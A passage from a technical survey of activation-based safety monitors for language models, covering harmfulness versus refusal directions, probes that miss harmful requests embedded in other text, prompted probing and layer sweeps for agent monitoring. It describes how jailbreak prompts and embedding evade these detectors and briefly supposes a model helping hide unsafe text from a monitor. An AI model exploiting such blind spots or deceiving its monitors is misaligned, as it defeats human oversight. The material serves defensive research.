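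The two ordinary groups each supply a cluster centre, the average of their hidden states at a given layer and position. The score of a new state h is

s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

A state with a positive score falls in the cluster of refused harmful requests, and one with a negative score falls in the cluster of accepted harmless requests. A harmful request that the model accepted should score above 0 at a position that reflects harmfulness and below 0 at a position that reflects refusal.

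In the earlier example with two coordinates, the harmful mean was (4, 1) and the harmless mean was (1, 2). The state (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.98 with the first and 0.80 with the second, so s is 0.18 and the state counts as harmful. The difference in means, with its threshold halfway between the classes, classified it as harmless. The two methods no longer disagree if all states share a large offset, as they do in most real models. Adding a coordinate of 100 to the front of every vector raises both cosines above 0.999 and changes s to −0.0001, so the state counts as harmless. For strongly anisotropic states, a threshold of 0 on s gives nearly the same result as the difference in means with a halfway threshold.

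Zhao and colleagues averaged s over each group of mistakes, layer by layer, at the last instruction token and at the last prompt token. The two positions gave opposite results.

| Group | Last instruction token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to refused harmful | closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | closer to accepted harmless | closer to refused harmful |

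The hidden states grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last instruction token and mainly by refusal at the last prompt token. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tried the two tokens before the last instruction token and every post-instruction token, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where both groups of mistakes fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models.

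One drawback of the last instruction token is that it differs from prompt to prompt. Marks and Tegmark found that states at the last word of a statement sometimes clustered by word, and something similar could happen here. Of the five harmful training examples that Arditi and colleagues print, one ends in a punctuation mark, compared with three of their five harmless examples. Zhao and colleagues drew on some of the same collections, so grouping by "harmfulness" could partly be grouping by how requests in each collection end. The comparison of four groups can't rule this out.

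### The reply-inversion test

Steering provides stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues computed two directions, each a difference between mean hidden states. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction is the difference between refused and accepted requests at the last prompt token. Adding either direction to the hidden states could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, the ninth, and the refusal direction raised it to 100% at the eleventh. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2.

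This doesn't show whether the directions represent different things. A model might refuse because it now treats the request as harmful, or because something has directly made refusal wording more likely. Reply inversion separates these explanations by changing the task so that a harmful request calls for an affirmative answer.

1. Take a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room.
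2. Put it in a prompt that describes what the user wants and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Run the model without steering. It answers "No", which is correct and is also a typical way to begin a refusal.
4. Add the harmfulness direction and see whether the answer changes. Then do the same with the refusal direction.
5. Repeat the test with the directions subtracted, and with harmful requests, for which the unsteered answer is "Certainly".

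The table shows how the answers shifted in Qwen2.

| Request and unsteered answer | Steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, "No" | added | towards "Certainly" | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | subtracted | towards "No" | mostly stays "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to a question about harm from "No" to "Certainly", even though "Certainly" sounds less like a refusal. A direction that only promoted refusals should have left the answer at "No", and one that tracked only punctuation would be unlikely to change it. If both directions represented harmfulness, adding the refusal direction should also produce "Certainly".

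The "No" in the refusal column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model would have given that answer anyway. Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request tended to produce "Certainly", which is more informative. If the direction encoded harmfulness, subtracting it should have made the request seem even less harmful and left the answer at "No". The result is consistent with a direction that shifts the model between refusing and agreeing, whatever the question.

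The two conditions differed in where the steering took place as well as in its direction. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the post-instruction tokens, because it had almost no effect when added only before the question. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because a model sometimes ignored it and answered the original request instead. The results were similar in Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, a direction taken from the last instruction token changed the answer more than directions taken from neighbouring positions.

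### How different the two directions are

The average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2, an angle of about 84°. Zhao and colleagues compared this with the cosine between the refusal direction and the states of new requests. That cosine averaged 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted, so 0.1 is low on this scale.

The scale is only a rough guide because it compares states with a direction rather than two directions with each other. Two random directions would usually have a cosine much closer to 0, so 0.1 is probably not due to chance, but directions computed from shuffled labels would be a stricter baseline.

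An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts at both positions. Any difference between the directions therefore comes from the position, not the labels. In Llama 3.1, the cosine between the two directions peaked near layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28.

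Arditi and colleagues' search also selected layer 12 for Llama 3 8B. The models are closely related, so the standard refusal direction for this family may come from a layer where harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart, and from a token next to the end of the instruction. This would explain why Arditi and colleagues couldn't say which concept the direction represented.

Chua and colleagues then looked for the same two concepts in the reply. They averaged the hidden states over its first 32 tokens and computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless replies, and a refusal direction from refusals and harmful replies to the same requests. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1, each direction from the prompt stayed aligned with its counterpart from the reply, while the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly at right angles. At layer 12, all four had collapsed onto roughly one axis.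 To find layers where the separation is clear, they used the score

layer score = (1 − |p|)(1 − |r|) · |c(harm)| · |c(refusal)|

where p is the cosine between harmfulness and refusal in the prompt, r is the same cosine in the reply, and each c is the cosine between a concept's prompt and reply directions. If p and r are 0.2 and 0.1 and the two values of c are 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.40. If all four cosines are 0.9, it is 0.008.

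They trained the models so that harmful requests would activate both directions together. In Llama 3.1, the average success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompt fell from 43% to 9%, and refusals of harmless XSTest requests fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts lowered the adversarial success rate to 16% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 23.9%. Linking the directions seems to help the model refuse the right requests, but this gives little evidence of how the model uses them without this training.

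Chua and colleagues report the same four-direction structure in five model families, so the result is less likely to be specific to Llama 2. Other 2026 papers support parts of it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The change in the hidden state that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with absolute cosines of at most 0.10. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 along a harmfulness direction mostly produced answers with warnings and rarely produced refusals. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that linear probes could detect harmfulness in base models, before any chat training. The chat versions differed mainly in how strongly and selectively their MLP layers promoted refusal.

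Harmfulness may still be encoded at the last prompt token. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a separate probe for each layer at that token and reached an AUROC of 0.946 for harmfulness at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues showed which property dominates the distances between states, but a probe can detect a weaker one. However, if the model refused most of the harmful test prompts, a probe that detected only refusal would also score well. Testing the probe on harmful prompts the model accepted and harmless prompts it refused would show which property it uses.

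Evidence also suggests that the harmfulness direction is more dependable in some models than in others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed it at the last instruction token in many small models trained on different mixtures of data. In 21 of the mixtures, models trained on the same mixture agreed about as closely on harmfulness as on refusal when the paper compared prompts only with others that ended in the same token. But in four other training runs it was unclear what the harmfulness direction measured, and the paper did not use it as a comparison for the refusal direction.

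### More than one direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal by keeping the best of many candidates, but others may have worked nearly as well. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found "concept cones" in which every direction could control refusal. A cone contains every direction made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basic directions. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone also contains (1, 1) and (3, 1).

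Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds involved harmful requests, while others involved requests that lacked information or that the model couldn't fulfill, such as a question that assumes it has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for harmful or inappropriate requests were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

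Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. Joad and colleagues used a test set in which the unsteered model refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any one direction raised both rates to between 92% and 100%. The replies differed in style, with one direction producing short expressions of confusion and others producing moral objections or warnings about the law. The similarity in rates is partly a ceiling effect, because rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had no clear effect at the strength used, and both rates stayed at about 50%.

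To explain the similarity, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a hidden state into a small number of features. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds. Different mixtures of these features can point in different directions and still promote refusal through the shared core. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found four to six directions per model that each induced refusal when added. Those models had been trained for that purpose, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

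Zhao and colleagues had found refusal directions to be much more alike. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hateful, harassing or violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other categories of harm, compared with only 0.6 for the corresponding harmfulness direction. Both papers' results can be right, because Zhao and colleagues compared only categories of harmful request, whereas Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to harm. They also studied different models and used only 32 prompts per class, which makes their directions noisier.

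Harmfulness directions from different categories had different effects in the reply-inversion test. Zhao and colleagues subtracted them from the hidden states of hateful, harassing or violent requests and counted how often the answer changed to "No". The directions for that same category and for adult content changed the answer in 100% of cases, compared with 32% for political campaigning and 52% for an average over all categories. A detector built from a few kinds of harm may therefore miss others.

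### Using the harmfulness score as a detector

Zhao and colleagues turned their score into a detector called Latent Guard. It computes s at the last instruction token in every layer, averages it over the layers, and classifies the request as harmful if the average is above 0. The cluster centres come from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to detect unsafe text, on five sets of prompts that the chat model had handled wrongly. Three sets were harmful requests altered to get past refusal by adding a meaningless suffix, rewording them persuasively or placing them in a ready-made template. The other two were the groups of mistakes. The table gives the percentage that each detector classified correctly.

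| Chat model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
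| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its largest advantages were on persuasion prompts, where it caught 75.0% of them on Qwen2 against 17.8%. Its largest shortfall was also on Qwen2, where it caught 53.5% of the template prompts against 91.4%.

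Latent Guard has some advantage in the last two columns because its cluster centres included requests from Sorry-Bench and XSTest, which also supplied those test prompts. It did clearly worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots.

| Detector | Safe messages passed | Unsafe messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% |
| Latent Guard on Qwen2 | 80.1% | 34.0% |
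| Latent Guard on Llama 3 | 83.5% | 31.7% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 2 | 35.3% | 72.7% |

The two columns average 70% for Llama Guard 3 and 54% to 58% for the three versions of Latent Guard, where guessing would give 50%. On Llama 2, Latent Guard flagged almost two thirds of the safe messages, which would make it unusable as a filter.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to differences between the training examples and the new texts. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Latent Guard on Qwen2 caught 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. After they added about 50 examples per category from the same dataset, Latent Guard caught 94.1% and improved in every other category too. These figures cover only unsafe texts, so they don't show whether the extra examples also led to more false alarms.

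The threshold may account for some of the errors. Zhao and colleagues chose 0 because it assigns a state to the closer centre, but they note that another value may work better. On ToxicChat, the Llama 2 version flagged far too many messages and the other two missed most unsafe ones, so one threshold evidently doesn't suit all three models. A developer could choose a false-positive rate and then set the threshold to match it, using validation data from the intended use.

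The average over layers is also crude, because it gives early layers, where the state may contain little about the request's meaning, the same weight as later ones. Suppose a harmful request scores −0.02 in half of the layers and 0.01 in the other half. The average is −0.005, so the detector treats the request as harmless, although the score is correct in half of the layers. Choosing the layers using validation data, as Arditi and colleagues did for steering, might avoid this.

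All three chat models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues present their work as proof that harmfulness and refusal can be separated, but say the result may not hold for larger models. Chua and colleagues extended the geometry to models of up to 72 billion parameters but did not build a detector from it.

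## Harmful requests that the last token does not reveal

A detector at the last prompt token classifies the whole prompt from one vector, and a harmful request may be hard to detect there if the prompt also contains other text. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, measured how often such a detector misses these requests and looked for earlier tokens where it could have detected them.

### The same request, alone and inside other text

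*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeSwitch, a safety system whose detector uses two small neural networks as probes. One estimates the probability that a request is harmful, the other the probability that the model will comply, and the system multiplies the two. At the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B, probes worked best in later layers. Han and colleagues noted that the probes sometimes missed a harmful request placed among harmless ones.

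Doda used the published SafeSwitch probe for Llama 3.1 8B and trained similar probes for Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The training prompts were ordinary harmful and harmless requests. Doda then tested the probes on new harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, the same requests embedded in other text (900 prompts), and the harmless but alarming requests from XSTest. The table gives the percentage of each set that the probes flagged.

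| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alone | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Harmful, inside other text | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless (XSTest) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

The probes also caught at least 96% of the direct requests in two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests alone do not explain the drop. A lower threshold would catch more of the embedded requests, but the probes already flag 23% to 36% of the harmless ones.

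### The share of a direction that a probe can read

Each probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers, which could be too few, so Doda trained wider probes with up to 1,024. Detection of embedded requests rose from 72.2% with the narrowest probe to 78.0% with the widest in Llama, and from 86.9% to 87.6% in Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo. A wider probe can use more directions, but a training set of only direct requests provides no information about which directions matter for embedded ones.

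The first layer of the probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with 64 rows. Adding a vector at right angles to every row leaves the result unchanged, so the probe reads only the part of a state that lies in the space spanned by the rows. For any direction d, Doda calculated

visible share = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Πd is the projection of d onto that space. Suppose states have three coordinates and the probe reads only the first. The direction (1, 2, 2) has a squared length of 9, and its visible part, (1, 0, 0), has a squared length of 1, so the visible share is 1/9, or about 11%.

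Doda computed this share for four differences between average states at the last prompt token.

| Difference in means | Llama | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful minus harmless training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Sorry-Bench minus XSTest | 6.7% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Embedded requests the probe caught minus those it missed | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Embedded requests the probe missed minus harmless training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

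About 96–98% of the last direction lies outside what the probe reads. Doda concludes that the surrounding text changes the last token's state in ways the probe cannot detect.

Llama's states have 4,096 coordinates, so a random direction would have an expected visible share of 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The direction for missed requests is slightly more visible than chance, and even the direction the probe learned from is about 90% invisible. The shares are useful mainly for comparing rows, and the first row's share is 2.6 to 5 times the last row's.

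Some of that gap comes from how Doda chose the prompts. The missed requests are those the probe scored low, as it does most harmless prompts, so the two groups should differ little in the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. Using all 900 embedded requests, caught and missed, would avoid this bias and better measure how the surrounding text changes the state.

### Earlier tokens and the whole sequence

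Doda also ran the same probes at every token of the prompt. By matching tokens, Doda located the original request in 87 of Llama's 250 missed prompts, 65 of Mistral's 118 and 127 of OLMo's 328. In all of these, the probe scored above its threshold of 0.5 on at least one token of the request. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

This suggests flagging a prompt if the probe's score passes the threshold at any position. That rule caught 100% of the embedded requests, but it also flagged 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts, on which Llama's highest score per prompt again averaged 0.998. A high score at the request's own tokens is weak evidence that the probe detected the harm there, because it scores just as high somewhere in almost any prompt.

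Taking the maximum score fails partly because any token can cause a false alarm. If each token of a harmless prompt had an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold, a prompt of 20 tokens would have a 64% chance of being flagged, and one of 100 tokens a 99% chance. These probes were also trained only on last prompt tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. A later section covers other pooling rules that can reduce the problem.

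Doda had more success with a model of the whole sequence of states in the user's text. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved conditions, each of which produces vectors around its own average. Doda reduced each hidden state to 64 principal components and fitted two such models, one to the harmful training prompts and one to the harmless ones. Each had only two conditions. The score of a prompt with T tokens is

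score = (log P(states | harmful model) − log P(states | harmless model)) / T

If a 50-token prompt has a log probability density of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,100 under the harmless one, its score is 100/50 = 2. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, makes the score an average, so a single unusual token affects it less than it would affect a maximum. Doda set the threshold using only the training prompts.

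| Share flagged by the sequence model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All embedded requests | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Embedded requests that the last-token probe missed | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model catches more embedded requests than the last-token probe and raises fewer than half as many false alarms on XSTest. However, Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same surrounding text. A detector that flagged every prompt containing such text would score equally well in the first row and raise no false alarms on XSTest, because XSTest prompts don't contain it. The results therefore do not show that the sequence model responds to the harmful request rather than to the text around it.

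Doda presents the sequence model as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector. The study is a single-author workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, and it reports no repeated training runs. Mistral's detection rate varied between 83.1% and 91.9% as the probe's width changed, without a steady trend, so differences of a few points may be noise. The drop for Llama and OLMo is much larger, also appears with a probe that Doda did not train, and fits the errors that Han and colleagues had described. It is therefore reasonable to believe that last-token probes can miss embedded requests, but the explanation in terms of visible directions needs independent tests.

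### Phrasing as another explanation

The probes may have learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer state. On Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from its training collections detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Doda's probes did far better on HarmBench, so the choice of training data matters a lot.

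Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful content of requests with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For Llama, the classifier correctly classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. When they also paraphrased these requests, the figure rose to 96.0%. The classifier had evidently treated the phrasing of the original requests as a sign of harm.

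If Doda's probes also relied on phrasing, they could score highly at the request's own tokens and lose the signal once other text follows. This would also explain why they flagged many XSTest prompts. In that case, better training data might help as much as reading from a different position. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (listed at ICLR), however, reports in its abstract that the last token's final hidden state is enough for a robust detector with few false alarms.

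### Inserting a header during the reply

A developer can also add tokens and read the state there, instead of searching the existing tokens for a better position. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the assistant header, the template markers that normally open the assistant's turn, while the model was writing its reply. They then applied a linear probe to the state at one of those markers.

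1. Pause the reply at a regular interval, for example every 25 tokens.
2. Make a temporary branch that reuses the stored attention computations for the text so far.
3. Add the assistant header to the branch and run the model on those few tokens.
4. Apply the probe to the state at the chosen header token. Stop the reply if the probe flags it. Otherwise discard the branch and continue.

The header never enters the main reply, so it does not affect what the model writes next. On 8-billion-parameter models, a check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length. A separate moderation model of the same size took almost 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token reply.

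Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful replies, reading a state every 25 tokens up to the 500th, which gave 600,000 examples. They trained one probe on the states at the inserted header and another on those at the last token the model had written. The header probes reached over 99.5% accuracy on held-out replies in every model family. The last-token probes did worse at every layer, by a margin that the researchers show in graphs and call substantial.

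The token that names the role, such as "assistant", was often the best one to read, and it sometimes worked better than the last token of the header. An inserted newline gave a weaker signal than the header tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, they read the state after the input normalisation of layer 15 of 32, though other middle layers and reading points worked almost as well.

Some of this accuracy could come from the source of the training texts. All the harmful replies came from one GPT model whose safeguards no longer worked, while the harmless ones came from two public datasets, so a probe could learn to recognise that model's style. Tests on other replies make it unlikely that style explains all of the accuracy. When adversarial prompts led Gemma 2 9B to write harmful replies itself, the checks reduced the attacks' success rate from over 50% to 2%. On the same model, they flagged 0.4% of replies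 to XSTest's harmless requests and at most 1.8% on any of seven ordinary benchmarks.

These false-positive rates count a reply as flagged if any check raises an alarm, so they also come from a maximum over positions. Taking the maximum works here, probably because the probe was trained on states from many points in a reply and is always applied to the same kind of token. Doda's probes were trained on one position and then used to score all the others.

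Zhao and colleagues found that the states at the last prompt token, which ends the ordinary assistant header, group mainly by whether the model refuses. The state at an inserted header might therefore show that the model is about to refuse, and the model often does refuse if it continues from there. But a distilled DeepSeek model refused less reliably after the header, and the probe still caught almost every harmful reply, so the state must contain more than the coming refusal.

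Inserting the header does not solve Doda's problem, because the method relies on what the model has already written. In plots for Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful and harmless states at the header overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated as the reply grew longer. A detector that must act before the first word of the reply needs another way to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

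### Adding a question before reading the state

A developer can append a question about the text and read the hidden state at the end of the question. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), two OpenAI researchers tested this method, called prompted probing, on a version of GPT-4o. They followed each passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and told the model to answer "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered.

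The question comes after the passage, so it leaves the passage's states unchanged, but the model now uses the last state to predict "Yes" or "No" instead of the first word of a reply. Attention may therefore collect the information relevant to the answer in that state. Tillman and Mossing propose this explanation but did not test it.

They compared prompted probing with an ordinary last-token probe on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probing gave better results, especially with few training examples. It also matched or beat the ordinary probe in all four comparisons where they trained on English text and tested on other languages, or trained on conversations and tested on other text. A layer about 75% of the way through the model worked best. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over all tokens made the probe worse,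 although taking the maximum helped with sparse autoencoder features.

With enough labelled examples, the probe also beat the model's own "Yes" or "No" answers, by a large margin for factual errors. But for harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing say that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best method.

The study covered only one model, and its test sets for harassment and violence had 522 passages each. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) investigated which part of the added text helps, using three open models and 13 datasets. They held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others. In one version of the added text, they asked the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign", and in another they asked it to choose "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant. The table gives averages over the nine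 datasets with malicious prompts.

| Model | AUROC: no added text, A/B, malicious/benign | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate: no added text, A/B, malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90, 0.93, 0.94 | 31%, 22%, 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.92, 0.94, 0.95 | 18%, 35%, 42% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 | 30%, 34%, 35% |

The meaningless labels raised AUROC about as much as the real ones did. This complicates Tillman and Mossing's explanation, since choosing between "A" and "B" doesn't require the model to collect information about malice. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the real labels clearly helped in Llama and Gemma, while the meaningless ones made Llama's probe worse.

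David and Fomin offer a geometric explanation for Gemma's gain in AUROC. Without added text, the malicious-minus-benign directions from different datasets had an average cosine of only 0.18, so a direction learned from some datasets transferred poorly to others. With a request to classify, the average cosine was 0.90. But Llama's directions already transferred well without added text, and its AUROC rose even more than Gemma's, so this does not explain Llama's gain.

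The method also improved the multi-token probes tested, and it adds little computation because the model processes only about 29 extra tokens. The best version for Llama still misses about half of the malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The datasets contain only chat-style prompts, so the results may not carry over to long conversations or to agents that use tools.

Tillman and Mossing warn that a model might also recognise the monitor's added question and help to hide unsafe text, particularly if the text came from a model with the same weights. A probe that adds no tokens cannot trigger this. Tillman and Mossing take the good results on factual errors as a sign that this is not yet a problem, but those tests gave the model no incentive to deceive. Follow-up questions about honesty, covered in the section on deception, are a harder test of the same idea.

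## Probing every layer for harmful agent behaviour

Adding a header or question changes what the model computes at the token a probe reads, but the developer still has to choose a layer. The usual method is a layer sweep, which fits the same kind of probe at every layer and compares the probes' scores on held-out texts. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) does this for the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B to detect harmful behaviour by AI agents.

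An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, sending emails or making payments. Its trajectory, the record of its work, contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the results. Some trajectories are unsafe because of their wording, as when the agent explains how to arm a drone. In others, no single message looks harmful. For example, a user might ask an agent to review an invoice, and the agent pays it. The payment may have the right name and amount, but it is unsafe because the user never authorised it, so a detector has to compare the payment with the request.

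### Data and method

Jiao and Anderson pooled 9,487 trajectories from six benchmarks, 3,996 of them unsafe. They set aside 1,900 for the final test and used the other 7,587 for training and validation. They kept trajectories with the same scenario and request on the same side of the split, so a probe couldn't score higher because a test scenario had appeared in its training data. The procedure has four steps.

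1. Run Qwen3-4B on the whole trajectory. It need not be the model that acted as the agent, and in one benchmark the agents were five other models.
2. At each layer, take the state at the last token, the mean state over all tokens, or the two joined end to end.
3. Standardise the coordinates and fit a logistic probe, with weights that make the safe and unsafe trajectories of every benchmark count equally. Recognising the benchmark then gives the probe no advantage in training.
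4. Divide the 7,587 trajectories into four parts, train on three and score on the fourth, and rotate. Choose the layer, the position and the strength of the penalty on large weights by these scores.

The chosen probe reads the hidden states at layer 22 and concatenates the last token's state with the mean state across tokens. Each of these two vectors has 2,560 coordinates, so the probe has 5,120 weights and a constant. The mean may add information that attention has not carried to the last token.

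The measure is macro-F1. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that really are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe trajectories that the probe flags, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the unsafe trajectories and one for the safe ones. Suppose 20 of 100 trajectories are unsafe, and a probe flags 15 of them along with 10 safe ones. For the unsafe class, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. For the safe class, F1 is 0.90, so macro-F1 is 0.78, or 78 on a scale of 100. A detector that flags nothing would be right on 80 of these trajectories, but its macro-F1 would be only 44.

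### What the sweep found

Validation macro-F1 rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. The chosen probe scored 80.7 on the test set. The best of three guard models (separate safety classifiers such as Llama Guard 3) scored 62.3, or 65.5 after Jiao and Anderson tuned its threshold for each benchmark.

The 1.9-point difference between layer 22 and the last layer is small. The 95% interval around the test score is ±1.9 points. The interval should be roughly half as wide for the validation set, which is about four times as large, but the sweep is still better evidence that early layers are poor than that layer 22 beats its neighbours.

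Using several layers helped more than choosing the best one. Jiao and Anderson picked the most useful coordinates from each layer, joined them and trained classifiers on them, which raised the test score to 86.2 in Qwen. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same step raised it from 81.6 to 85.4. Not all of this gain comes from the extra layers, because these classifiers are larger and the final score averages several of them. In Qwen, averaging a selection of the original single-layer probes, which could differ in layer, position and penalty, had already reached 85.4.

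Reading a middle layer also allows early exit, which means stopping the computation after the last layer the detector reads. Dropping the 14 layers above layer 22 should save 14/36, or about 39%, of the model's computation, based on layer count and not measured time. The multi-layer version still scored 85.3 when restricted to the first 22 layers. The saving applies only when the model serves solely as a detector. If a probe reads the agent's own states, the upper layers must still run to produce the agent's next action.

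### Studies that favour other layers

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found that later layers worked better in some models. They classified texts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for 14 categories of harm. Their classifier computes two weighted sums and calls a text unsafe if either passes its threshold. For each model, they measured the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average accuracy. This correlation is 1 if every layer has a higher average accuracy than the one before.

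| Model | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct | 0.66 | −0.05 to 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | −0.21 | −0.79 to 0.56 |

Uehara and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model, moves information about safety towards later layers. That is possible, but the intervals for the two 9B models overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Accuracy also varied by only about 3 percentage points between the layers of a model, compared with 8 between models. They used layer 32 for their main experiments on the 9B chat model, although layer 30 had scored best. They explain that layer 32 is the last one and that they had run experiments there before finishing the sweep.

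Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested nine chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts. They read the hidden states at the last prompt token and used part of the training data to choose the best layer. The table gives the average AUROC for the three models in each family.

| Family | Last layer | Best single layer | Scores from all layers combined |
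|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.958 |
| Qwen3 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.947 |

Choosing a layer gained 0.014 or 0.015 in each Gemma model and at most 0.005 in the other models. Combining layers helped more, particularly at a low false-positive rate. When Sim and Park allowed 3% of harmless prompts to be flagged, the best single layer caught 56% of the harmful ones and the combination caught 64%. The combination used each layer's probe score. Including the changes in score from one layer to the next gave almost no further improvement, consistent with the modest benefit of layer-to-layer changes in Damirchi and colleagues' truth detector.

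The studies differ in several ways that could affect which layer works best. Judging a trajectory may require comparing an action with an earlier request, whereas many BeaverTails answers are clearly harmful when read alone. Token position also matters, because the upper layers at the last token are predicting the next word, which may hide a property that the next word doesn't depend on. Jiao and Anderson's probe used the mean over tokens as well as the last token.

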